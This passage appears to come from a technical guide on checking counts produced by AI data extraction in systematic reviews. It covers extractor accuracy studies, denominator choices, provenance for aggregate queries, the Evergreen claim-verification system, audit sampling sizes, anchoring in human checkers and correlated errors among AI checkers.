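Elicit changed its underlying system during the study, which gave Lagisz and colleagues an unplanned third run. The new "high accuracy" mode agreed with the first run on 77% of the values and 10% of the quotes. It supplied a quote for all but two of the 536 values, while the first run left 72 without one. But its accuracy was 82%, slightly lower than before, a drop that could be due to chance.

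### The funding field

AI tools can get a field like "names a funder" wrong, even though it needs only one fact, which papers usually state in a standard form near the end. Funding was among the worst fields in the Elicit study. Lagisz and colleagues tried to extract funding disclosures in six of the reviews, and their prompt reached the required accuracy in only one. The tool failed to find the funding statement in most of the studies they assessed, although people recognise such statements easily. The same tool passed in all seven reviews when asked whether a paper had a conflict-of-interest statement or described the authors' contributions.

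It isn't clear why funding was so much harder. The result comes from one tool in 2024 and 2025, with a handful of articles per review, and a current model reading the full text might well do better. Still, a field that looks easy to extract may not be. Someone who wants to report that 208 of 400 trials name a funder should first test the extractor on a few dozen trials and read each report it marked "no".

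The tool also produced false positives. It sometimes reported a conflict-of-interest statement that did not exist, and it often counted a mention of ethics approval as protocol registration.

Lagisz and colleagues could compare Elicit directly with people on 26 of the fields, most of them about reporting. Two human extractors disagreed on 1.9% of the values, while Elicit differed from the agreed answer on 10.6%. The comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which a person verified the AI's work and the data were more complicated, was more favourable to AI.

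### Newer figures

The company behind Elicit reports higher accuracy. In a 2026 announcement, it puts Elicit's accuracy at 96% for data on methods, participants and interventions. It also cites a randomised trial in which Elicit's "hallucination rate" was 1.0% over 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. An older company page, *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review*, cites an outside evaluation in which 1,502 extractions were correct and 9 were incorrect, or 99.4% correct.

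Some of the gap between these figures and the independent tests may be real progress, since the independent tests used versions from 2024 and 2025. Some of it probably comes from what the company chose to measure. A hallucination rate counts invented values but not missing ones, which were the most common error in most of the independent studies. An extractor with a 1% hallucination rate could still miss a tenth of the data. *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review* (2026), a November conference abstract, gives a similar accuracy of 95.6% for another AI-assisted workflow, measured against Cochrane reviews.

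Published tests lag well behind the models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* appeared in August 2026 but tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 536 papers. In September, *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) reported results for 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The strongest models available at the end of 2026 probably make fewer errors than any of these. The order of difficulty is more likely than the scores to hold for newer models, because it has been much the same for every model so far.

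| Kind of field | Example | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in a standard form | Year of publication | 97% correct | Zabaleta and Lin |
| One fact, usually stated outright | Study design | Complete in 30 of 30 articles with Elicit, 29 of 30 with GPT-4o | Helms Andersen and colleagues |
| Data specific to the review | The review's main outcome | Complete in 22 of 30 articles with Elicit, 21 of 30 with GPT-4o | Helms Andersen and colleagues |
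| A category that takes judgement | Main discipline of a paper | Under 60% correct | *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* |
| Several categories at once | Computational approach | Overlap of 0.37 with the human labels | Zabaleta and Lin |
| An open-ended list | Limitations of a study | 25% recovered by the strongest models | Zabaleta and Lin |

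The overlap score divides the number of categories that both the model and the people chose by the number that either chose, so it penalises extra categories as well as missing ones. The labels are also open to dispute, because Zabaleta and Lin checked that repeated labelling gave consistent results for the screening stages but did not have independent annotators label every field. A high score can be misleading. In the disease-spread study, the correct answer to one question was "yes" for all 536 papers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on it.

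The best fields for counting ask for one stated fact and allow one answer. A question such as "what are the study's limitations?" is better split into several yes-or-no fields, each with its own definition.

Because AI extraction errors lean towards omission, they are less likely to cancel out in a count. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a small model checked whether papers on computational materials science reported the settings needed to repeat their calculations. An expert judged that 18% of the settings were truly unreported. The model found only 67% of the reported ones, so it missed about 27% of all the settings. If each of those were recorded as "not reported", the false "not reported" entries would outnumber the true ones. Similar omissions would lower a count of trials that name a funder and raise a count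 of trials that don't.

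## Computing the count and tracing it back to rows

Once the table is full, a short query produces both numbers in "208 of 400":

```
SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN names_funder = 'yes' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS named,
       COUNT(*) AS total
FROM trials;
```

The first part adds 1 for every row whose cell contains "yes" and 0 for every other row, and `COUNT(*)` counts all the rows. Anyone who can read SQL can see choices in the query that "52%" alone doesn't show. `ELSE 0` treats every cell that doesn't contain "yes" as a "no", even a blank one, and `COUNT(*)` gives the right total only if each row is one trial.

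### What silence counts as

Suppose that, of the 192 rows without a "yes", 170 are for reports that do not mention funding, 12 are for reports that state the trial had no funding, and 10 have a blank cell because the extractor could not open the file. The share then depends on which of these rows stay in the denominator.

| Rows in the denominator | Calculation | Share that name a funder |
|---|---|---|
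| All rows | 208 / 400 | 52.0% |
| All except blank cells | 208 / 390 | 53.3% |
| All except blank cells and unfunded trials | 208 / 378 | 55.0% |
| Only trials that say something about funding | 208 / 220 | 94.5% |

The second line takes only a small change to the query, because `COUNT(names_funder)` skips blank cells.

For a claim about what trials report, silence should count as "no", since a report that never mentions funding hasn't named a funder. Blank cells are different because nobody knows what those reports say. They could raise the count to at most 218 (54.5%), so the majority holds whatever they contain.

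If the claim is about who funded the trials, a trial that reports no funding source counts as "unknown", and the choice of denominator matters much more. In the Irish study by Clyne and colleagues, 89 of 752 trials cited industry funding. That is 12% of all the trials but 26% of the 340 that reported a source. If every trial that reported no source also had industry funding, the share would be 67%. The 12% is therefore best described as the share of trials that disclosed industry funding.

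*Creatine supplementation and resistance training*, a review of 61 trials, counts four funding categories separately: 37 trials had industry sponsorship, 12 had only university or government funding, 3 stated that they had no funding, and 9 did not report their funding. It reports industry sponsorship as 61% of all trials. Excluding the 9 trials that did not report their funding would raise the figure to 71%, and also excluding the 3 unfunded trials would raise it to 76%.

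*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a guideline for reporting systematic reviews, already asks reviewers to list the variables they collected, such as funding sources, and to describe any assumptions about missing or unclear information. An AI system could do the same in a sentence, such as "208 of 400 trials named a funder, and 10 reports would not open".

A study can also have several kinds of funding, so the funding table in *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* has 155 entries for 97 funded studies. Government money supported 59 of them, which is 61% of the studies but only 38% of the entries. A "kind of funder" field that allows only one value would force the extractor to choose, so a claim about the most common kind needs a separate yes-or-no field for each kind.

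### Reports, trials and patients

So far each trial has had exactly one report. Page and colleagues define a study as an investigation and a report as a document about it. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* points out that a preprint and its journal version are two reports of one study. One report can also contain several studies.

Suppose 30 of the 400 rows are second reports of trials already in the table, so there are only 370 trials. If both reports name a funder in all 30 pairs, merging them gives 178 out of 370, or 48.1%. If none of these reports names a funder, merging gives 208 out of 370, or 56.2%. Merging only 16 pairs of "yes" rows would bring the share down to half (192 of 384). Large, well-funded trials probably publish more reports than small ones, so duplicates may well inflate the share of trials that name a funder.

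The two reports in a pair can also have different answers. If all 30 pairs have one "yes" and one "no", counting a trial as "yes" when either report names a funder gives 56.2%. This rule suits a claim about trials. For a claim about main articles, it is better to use only the main article's answer, which gives as little as 48.1% if the funder appears only in the secondary reports. Li and colleagues advise against discarding secondary reports because they may contain information that the main report lacks.

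Merging also requires knowing which reports come from the same trial. Code assigns an ID to each document, so the table needs a second ID for the trial. A registration number is the simplest link, but Clyne and colleagues found one in only 134 of the 418 Irish trials published since 2005. Li and colleagues suggest other clues, including authors, hospitals, doses, dates, numbers of participants and grant numbers. They warn that two reports of one trial may not cite each other or share an author. Grant numbers can bias the merging because they usually appear in reports that name a funder, so a program that relies on them will find more "yes" pairs than "no" pairs.

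Counting patients can change the figure even more. If the 208 trials that name a funder average 300 patients each and the other 192 average 100, then 62,400 of 81,600 patients (76%) were in trials that name a funder. Both 52% and 76% are correct, but a reader can't tell which one a phrase like "most of the evidence" refers to.

### Which rows prove the result

The simplest provenance record for the count is a list of the 208 trial IDs. Database researchers have defined more precisely what such a record must contain.

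*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses the example of a department with three employees, whose salaries are 20, 10 and 15. Their rows get the tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃. A query that lists departments returns this one with the label p₁ + p₂ + p₃, where the plus sign means "or", because any one row is enough to put the department on the list. Setting p₃ to zero simulates removing the third employee, and the department stays on the list.

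A label on the row isn't enough for the salary total, because the total itself changes from 45 to 30 when the third row goes. Storing a separate answer for every combination of rows would take seven lines for three employees and more than 10¹²⁰ for 400 trials. Amsterdamer and colleagues put the tokens inside the value instead:

total = p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15

The symbol ⊗ ties each amount to its row. In a count, every amount is 1, so the expression for 208 has 208 terms. If a checker finds that trial T-137 doesn't name its funder after all, they can set its token to zero and get 207 without rerunning the extractor.

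A "no" row adds nothing to the count, so it has no term in this expression. But the claim "exactly 208" depends on the 192 "no" rows as much as on the others. In *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, Grädel and Tannen (2017) give each row two possible tokens, one for meeting the condition and one, with a bar on top, for not meeting it. "Some" becomes a sum and "all" becomes a product, where multiplication means "and". A false statement comes out as zero, which doesn't show why it is false, so they compute the expression for its negation instead.

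Take three trials, of which A and B name a funder and C doesn't:

| Claim | Verdict | Expression | Rows needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one names a funder | True | a + b | A or B |
| All name a funder | False | c̄ (for the opposite claim) | C |
| At least two name a funder | True | a · b | A and B |
| Exactly two name a funder | True | a · b · c̄ | A, B and C |

Lee and colleagues derived the expressions for counts. Let W be any set of k rows:

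at least k = the sum, over every W, of ∏ p(t) for the rows t in W

exactly k = the sum, over every W, of ∏ p(t) for the rows in W × ∏ p̄(t) for the rows outside W

The sign ∏ means "multiply together". A majority of 400 is at least 201, and any 201 of the 208 "yes" rows prove it, so there are about three trillion such proofs. "Exactly 208" has only one proof, which contains all 400 rows.

*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) shows why "at least" claims don't need the negative rows. For "at least two of three", the paper lists all four qualifying cases: each of the three pairs with the third row absent, and all three rows together. When the cases are combined, the absence conditions cancel out, because a third "yes" can't make the claim false.

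Their method can also calculate the probability that a claim is true if each row has its own independent probability. If three rows are each 90% likely to be a true "yes", the probability that at least two of them are is 97.2%. For an AI-made table, this figure would probably be too high, since one vague definition can cause the same error in many rows.

### Turning a sentence into a query

Evergreen, the system that Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, applies this theory to claims that an AI system has already written. It was designed for summaries of customer reviews and support conversations. A language model splits the summary into separate claims and replaces vague references with names. A model then turns each claim into a query, which for the majority claim would have three steps:

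1. Ask a model whether each report names a funder.
2. Calculate the proportion of "yes" answers.
3. Check whether that proportion is above 0.5.

Other claims need steps that filter, group or rank the rows. For words such as "common", the researchers supplied a cut-off as a hint, for example "at least 10%". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the queries, which cost about five cents and took ten seconds each. The researchers read every query and found each one equivalent to the one they had written by hand.

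Evergreen calls the model on a row only when the query reaches that row, so its methods for saving money matter when the labels don't exist yet. If the trial table is already filled in, counting all 400 rows requires no model calls.

### Stopping early

After Evergreen reads s of n rows and finds c "yes" rows, the final count must lie between c and c + (n − s). Evergreen can confirm "at least k" as soon as c reaches k, and reject it once c + (n − s) falls below k. The 201st "yes" or the 200th "no" settles the majority claim. With 208 "yes" rows in random order, Evergreen reaches the 201st after about 386 reports on average, so stopping early saves only about 14 calls. It saves far more on "every trial names a funder", which fails at the first "no".

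Early stopping also works within groups. When checking whether every McDonald's location in a dataset has multiple complaints about service, Evergreen stops reading a location's reviews after finding two complaints. If it runs out of reviews for a location before finding two, it rejects the whole claim.

Relevance sorting puts the most promising texts first. A model writes a search query, a list of words that relevant texts should contain and a list of words they shouldn't. Software then ranks the texts by all three, which takes little computation compared with having a model read them. Sorting helps with claims of "at least one" and other small counts. It doesn't help when an "at least one" claim is false, because Evergreen then has to read every text.

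### Checking the estimate after every row

For larger counts and proportions, Evergreen reads rows in random order and stops when an estimate is clear enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unsuitable for this because its guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If someone recalculates the interval after every row and stops when it first lies entirely above 50%, the overall risk of error exceeds 5%, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled.

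A confidence sequence solves this "peeking" problem. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, define it as a series of ranges C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on such that

Pr(the true value lies in every Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value, no matter how often someone looks or when they stop. The guarantee holds for any set of rows, as long as they are read in random order.

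For yes-or-no rows, the calculation starts by giving every possible total a weight, for example the same weight for each total from 0 to 400. Each new row updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A total stays in the range as long as

starting weight / current weight < 1/α

At 95% confidence, a possible total drops out of the range when its weight falls to a twentieth of its starting value. Poor starting weights make the range wider, but the guarantee still holds. In an example with 650 green balls and 350 red ones, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most were green.

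Sampling saves less work when the result is close. For 400 trials with equal starting weights, and a sample that mirrors the whole table, the formula would establish a majority after about 90 trials if the true share were 65%, but only after about 380 if it were 52%. Evergreen uses a later method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, so its exact numbers would differ, but no sampling method can settle such a close result from a small sample.

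Evergreen can't combine this with relevance sorting in the same step, because sorted rows are no longer in random order. When a query needs several estimates, it divides the permitted 5% error among them. With 62 restaurant locations, each would get about 0.08%.

Evergreen's estimates also relax the meaning of "all" and "exactly". In the tests, it could accept an "all" claim once the lower end of the range reached 95%, which would allow 20 exceptions among 400 trials. It could accept "exactly 208" if the range lay within 5% of 208, roughly from 198 to 218, though some of those totals aren't a majority of the 400 trials.

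### Citations with nothing to spare

Evergreen returns only one of the possible proofs with each verdict. For "at least 201", it would cite the first 201 "yes" rows it found. Lee and colleagues call such a set minimal because no smaller part of it would prove the claim. When Evergreen stops on an estimate, it cites only the rows it has sampled, which support the verdict statistically but don't prove it.

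A minimal proof cites only as many rows as the claim needs, so one wrong citation invalidates it. With Claude Opus 4.6, 94% of Evergreen's citations matched the reference labels. At that rate, about 12 of 201 citations would be wrong, leaving 189 correct. The full table is safer for a close claim because it keeps all 208 "yes" rows and the 192 others.

### How well Evergreen did

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims, half of them true, about six datasets. Three datasets contained restaurant reviews and three contained customer support conversations from Twitter. Each dataset had between 1,197 and 3,167 texts. The F1 scores below measure how well each system detected the false claims.

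| System | Model | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evergreen, all optimisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| Evergreen, no optimisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $15.88 |
| Evergreen, all optimisations | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |
| Recursive language model | Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| One prompt with as much text as fits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | $0.95 |
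| Retrieval agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | $2.84 |

The recursive language model, which writes its own code and calls a second model from it, was the strongest outside system. Evergreen, using the much weaker Qwen3-VL, scored slightly higher at a seventh of the cost. The saving is more convincing than the lead in quality, because the two systems' accuracy differed by only two percentage points, less than one claim out of 32, and their F1 scores overlapped across three runs.

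With Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 false claims but rejected two true ones. The single-prompt system missed evidence that didn't fit in its input, and the retrieval agent guessed quantities from the texts it retrieved. Evergreen's arithmetic was sound, so its errors came from wrong labels. It had trouble with close rankings and exact counts, where a few wrong labels can change the answer.

Early stopping saved the most money. Switching it off made claims 9.5 times as expensive to check with Claude Haiku 4.5, while switching off the estimates made them about three times as expensive. Reading less also corrected one verdict. The claim that no review of a restaurant mentioned vegan options was true, but Haiku wrongly found a counterexample when it read all 1,609 reviews. A labeller that is wrong about 1% of the time would produce about 16 false alarms in that many reviews, and any one of them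 would be enough to refute the claim.

The reference answers are less certain than the scores suggest. Lee and colleagues wrote the reference queries by hand, but three AI models labelled the texts by majority vote. One researcher checked 104 of those labels without seeing the models' answers and agreed with 98.1%. If about 2% of labels were wrong across the 2,687 Uber conversations, there would be around 50 errors, enough to make the benchmark's claim that 776 customers complained about driver behaviour false. The reference also ran on an unoptimised version of Evergreen, so the test could miss flaws in the general approach.

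Evergreen takes the set of rows as given, so it would still confirm the majority if screening had wrongly rejected 16 trials that name no funder. Its confidence sequences also miss labelling errors, because they estimate how many rows the model would label "yes" if it read them all. If 219 trials named a funder but the model labelled only 208 of them "yes", more sampling would bring the estimate closer to 208, not 219. Finding that error requires someone to compare the labels with the sources.

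### Estimates that update as the model reads

Evergreen needs only enough precision for a verdict. Online aggregation, an older database technique, shows the user a running estimate that improves as more rows come in. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text with a system called OLLA. OLLA groups similar texts, samples from every group, and regroups the texts as the model's labels arrive. This keeps the sample from missing one kind of text by chance.

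In two tests on BBC news articles, OLLA came within 1% of the correct average in less than 4% of the time needed to process everything. The time needed to narrow its confidence interval to 5% varied much more, from 2.6% of the full processing time for the average length of positive film reviews to 61% for the average age in a set of CVs.

OLLA uses ordinary confidence intervals, so a user who watches the estimate and stops when it looks precise enough has the peeking problem. Its fast results are also weak evidence of how it would perform on counts. The two news tests averaged numbers of likes and views that had been artificially added to the articles. If those numbers were unrelated to an article's topic, putting an article under the wrong topic would barely change the average, but it would change a count of articles by one. The models that Hui and colleagues tested mislabelled 5% to 10%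 of the news articles and 12% to 16% of the film reviews.

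## What a random check of rows proves

Only someone who opens a source can tell whether its row is right. Opening all 400 reports would show which rows are wrong, but checking a random sample takes less work and can still set an upper limit on the share of wrong rows. How low that limit is depends on how many rows the checker draws and how well the checker reads them.

### The procedure

Whoever runs the pipeline first freezes the table by saving a copy and publishing its hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited a cell. The draw comes afterwards and uses random numbers generated after the extractor has finished, such as dice rolls. If the extractor or the person running it could predict which rows the checker would open, those rows might get more care, and their accuracy would be a poor guide to the rest. The PCAOB's sampling standard says every item should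 have a chance of selection, though it also allows simpler schemes, such as taking every hundredth item from a random starting point.

The checker also needs to write down what counts as an error before reading anything. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024) and HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, both ask auditors to do this. Otherwise, a checker who hopes the table is good can excuse a doubtful row after seeing it. In the trial table, the definition would settle whether a "yes" is wrong when the report only thanks a company for the tablets. It should also cover reports the checker can't obtain. GAO generally tells auditors to count such items as errors unless they find another way to test them.

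The checker records whether each error is a false "yes" or a false "no", because the two move the count in opposite directions. The cause also matters. The PCAOB separates carelessness from misunderstood instructions, and this distinction is even more useful with an AI extractor, because an extractor that mistook an author's employer for the funder in one row probably did so in others. A search for quotes that name only a university would find many of those rows.

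The checker also has to choose the decision rule before drawing the sample. For example, the rule could be to accept the table if a sample of 59 rows contains no errors, and otherwise to repair the table and draw a new sample. A new sample is necessary because the old one describes the table as it was before the repair.

### Why 59 rows

Suppose that a share p of the rows in a very large table is wrong. One random row is right with probability 1 − p, so n random rows are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% of the rows are wrong, the chance that 59 rows are all right is

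0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

If 5% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of 58 has a 0.0510 chance of containing no errors, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings the chance below 5%. Here, "95% confidence" means that if 5% or more of the table were wrong, fewer than one check in twenty would find no errors. It doesn't mean that the table has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how reliable the extractor was.

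For any other error rate p, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, or roughly 3 / p. Audit manuals differ slightly on the sample size for a 5% error rate. GAO uses 58 items, the PCAOB gives an example with 60, and HUD OIG rounds up to 65.

The calculation above is the simplest case of the binomial distribution. If the rule allows up to c errors in n rows, the chance that a table passes is

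P(pass) = the sum, for x from 0 to c, of C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x rows out of n. This treats the table as endless. In a real table, each row the checker draws leaves fewer rows behind, and the hypergeometric distribution takes that into account. For a table of N rows with D wrong ones,

P(pass) = the sum, for x from 0 to c, of C(D, x) · C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

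Zipf and Valliant's *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit* describes a function for the statistical language R that finds the sample size both ways. The table below gives the number of rows that must all be right for 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong rows in a table of 400 | Sample from a very large table | Sample from 400 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 29 | 28 |
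| 5% | 20 | 59 | 55 |
| 2% | 8 | 149 | 124 |
| 1% | 4 | 299 | 211 |

The number of rows that need checking grows much more slowly than the table. Ruling out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence takes 57 clean rows from a table of 1,000 and 45 from a table of 100. HUD OIG's guide suggests checking at least 20 items when there are 100 to 199. But at the same confidence level, 20 clean rows from a table of 199 rule out only 27 or more errors, which is an error rate of about 14%.

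### Allowing for some errors

A rule that allows no errors rejects many good tables. If only 1% of the rows in a large table are wrong, a sample of 59 will include at least one wrong row 45% of the time. A larger sample with a few permitted errors gives the same protection against bad tables and rejects fewer good ones. GAO publishes such sample sizes for 90% confidence, and the other columns below come from the binomial formula. All sizes are for a tolerable error rate of 5%.

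| Errors allowed | Rows for 90% confidence (GAO) | Rows for 95% confidence | Chance that a table with 1% wrong rows fails the 95% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 78 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 7% |

The checker has to choose a line of this table in advance. If they started with 59 rows, found one error, and then drew 34 more to use the second line, a checked table with 5% wrong rows would have two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing would rise from about 5% to 7.5%. GAO tells auditors not to evaluate an enlarged sample with the same tables for this reason. Someone who wants to keep adding rows can use a confidence sequence, which accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

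Ready-made plans can also be weaker than they appear. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, an older guide, reprints a plan from industrial quality control that suits a table of 301 to 400 rows. The checker reads 60 rows and accepts the table if no more than two are wrong. The plan is meant to pass tables with an error rate of up to 2%, but it has up to a 10% chance of passing a table with 8.5% of its rows wrong, which would be 34 rows in the trial table.

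### How much error the claim can bear

An error rate of 5% may be harmless for one claim and fatal for another. If 300 of 400 trials named a funder, 20 false "yes" rows would leave the majority intact. With 208, eight are enough to undo it. So for this claim the tolerable error rate is below 2%, and the usual 59 rows are too few. The chance that all eight false rows escape a sample of 59 is

(341/400) × (340/399) × … × (334/393) = 0.276

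The check therefore meets at least one of them about 72% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 124 rows.

Only false "yes" rows could overturn the majority, since correcting a false "no" would make it larger. The checker can therefore sample from the 208 "yes" rows alone, and checking 64 of them gives the same 95% chance. This is a simple form of stratified sampling, which divides the table into groups and samples each one separately. Dividing the table doesn't help much by itself. If the checker split the 59 rows in proportion to the groups, taking 31 "yes" rows and 28 "no" rows, the chance of drawing a false "yes" would be 73%, hardly better than before. Taking all 59 from the "yes" rows would raise it to 93%. For a claim of "exactly 208", errors in both directions matter, so the checker has to sample both groups.

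Random errors are usually less dangerous than errors in the worst places. Suppose the extractor gets 16 rows wrong, and each error is equally likely to be a false "yes" or a false "no". Most of the errors cancel out, and the chance that they undo the majority is about 4%. A check of 59 rows would find at least one of them about 93% of the time. Eight false "yes" rows would always undo the majority, and the check would miss them far more often. Such errors can occur without anyone planting them. For example, an extractor that counts drug suppliers as funders would make all its errors in that direction. The more common AI error, missing a fact, produces false "no" rows instead.

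Checking 64 rows still can't establish whether the majority claim is true. If two of the 208 "yes" rows were false, the true count would be 206, still a majority, but the sample would include at least one of the false rows about half the time, and the table would fail. With such a narrow margin, it may be better to check every "yes" row, which would mean reading 208 reports, or at least 208 quotes. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling.

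### Accuracy per cell and accuracy per row

The more cells a row has, the more likely it is to contain an error. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested five models on documents with carefully corrected answers. On financial texts with seven fields, GPT-5 filled in 94.9% of the cells correctly but got every cell right in only 70.0% of the documents.

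If errors were independent across cells, all seven cells would be right about 0.949⁷, or 69%, of the time, which is close to the second figure. On documents with up to 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 was right in 97.9% of the cells and 46% of the documents. Independent errors would have left only about 30% of those documents without a mistake. The errors must have been concentrated in some documents, so accuracy per cell does not reliably predict accuracy per row.

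The claim determines which of the two to use. The majority depends only on the funding cell in each row, so a wrong grant size shouldn't count against it. A claim about government-funded trials with grants above €1 million depends on two cells, and an error in either can cause a trial to be miscounted. GAO's older guide uses the strictest definition in an example about typing up questionnaires, where a record counts as wrong if it has any error. A checker who applied that definition to all six cells in each row of the trial table could reject the table even if its funding column had no errors.

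One error can also cause others. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for a study of 100 trials, has 70 fields per trial, 26 of which depend on another field. If a reviewer picks the wrong main outcome, its date and result will be wrong too. The researchers plan to count this as one error, which is sensible for judging the extractor, but a claim about the results would still include all the wrong values.

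### Reading the quote, reading the source or extracting again

The formulas so far assume that the checker recognises every wrong row. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss errors in the documents. If a checker notices a share s of the wrong rows, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − sp)ⁿ. A checker who notices 80% of wrong rows needs 74 clean rows instead of 59 to rule out a 5% error rate, and one who notices half needs 119.

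The quickest check is to read the supporting quote and decide whether it justifies the value. This takes seconds and exposes quotes that are about something else, but it can miss a genuine quote that is misleading out of context. For example, a report might state on its first page that "the Norland Research Council supported this work", which seems to justify a "yes" for funding, then explain at the end that the Council paid for an earlier survey and the trial itself had no funding.

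Reading the whole source finds that contradiction. It is also the only way to verify a "not reported" entry, which has no quote to check. The checker has to look wherever a funding statement might appear, including the notes after the references and any supplementary files.

A checker can also fill in the row again from the source without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to the plan for the 100-trial study, while reviews with less time often have one person extract and another verify. Independent extraction takes the longest, and someone has to settle the disagreements. If nobody rereads the cells where the two answers agree, as in that plan, a mistake that both extractors made counts as correct.

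| What is wrong with the row | Reading the quote | Reading the whole source | Extracting again without the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quote doesn't support the value | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Another passage contradicts the quote | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The cell is "not reported", but the source has the fact | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The value is a plausible misreading | May miss it | May miss it | Usually shows a disagreement |
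| Everyone reads a vague definition the same wrong way | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The methods work well together. In the trial table, a checker could read all 208 quotes, then read the whole report behind each row in a random sample. The checker should estimate the error rate from the sample, because reading only the quotes can't reveal every kind of error.

### Checkers who have seen the AI's answer

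People who see a suggested answer tend to favour it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 people who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Without seeing GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When other groups saw the labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

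Showing checkers the AI's suggestions would badly distort a spot-check. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when judged against people who had worked alone and 0.79 when judged against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. Seeing the suggestions also changed the counts. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of 200 excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions found it in 19.

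Having several checkers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same answer. In the version that highlighted GPT-4's labels, 38% of those labels were chosen by all five people, up from 8% without suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time either, as people took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the difference.

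Themes are a matter of judgement, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist the suggestions better than these paid online workers did. A field such as "names a funder" is less open to anchoring. In the systematic reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, people who verified Claude's rows were at least as accurate as people who worked without AI. Still, hiding the model's answer at first takes little effort. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their writers, annotators see the model's output only after recording their own answers. Comparing the two afterwards is also useful, because the model sometimes caught things that people had missed.

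### When the checker is another AI system

If an AI checker's judgements were reliable, it could read all 400 reports and no sample would be needed. Such a checker can improve a table. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received the document and the first model's values and could revise them. Its values matched the reference answers 80.5% of the time, up from 73.3% for the first model. The gain was larger on difficult cases, from 61.1% to 76.6%. But about a fifth of all values still didn't match after the check.

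Planting errors is a good way to find out what a checker misses. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) put deliberate mistakes into a table covering ten sources and asked a language model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed two swapped columns and entries moved to the wrong sources, which made 40 cells wrong, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells. The same test works on people, and the share of planted errors that a checker finds estimates s in the formula above.

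Using the extractor to check its own work is particularly risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images, with each model judging wrong answers from itself and five others. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily, even in a new conversation that didn't reveal who had written them. Using a better extractor may not help. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as answerers and checkers and found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder to reject, because they contained fewer obvious slips and contradictions.

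Running the extractor again doesn't expose errors that recur in every run, as the repeated Elicit runs showed. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven leading models each extracted measurements of how proteins bind calcium five times. On average, 76.4% of the values were right every time, 4.4% were wrong every time, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, so repetition could expose errors only in that last group.

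A different model is a better choice, but its mistakes aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies made them.

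For a yes-or-no field, two models that are both wrong always agree, since there is only one wrong answer. The usefulness of comparing them therefore depends on how often they get the same row wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 20 of the 400 trials. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about one trial, and comparing their answers would expose nearly all the other errors. If they shared half their errors, ten wrong rows would pass as confirmed, which is enough to overturn the majority if they are false "yes" rows.

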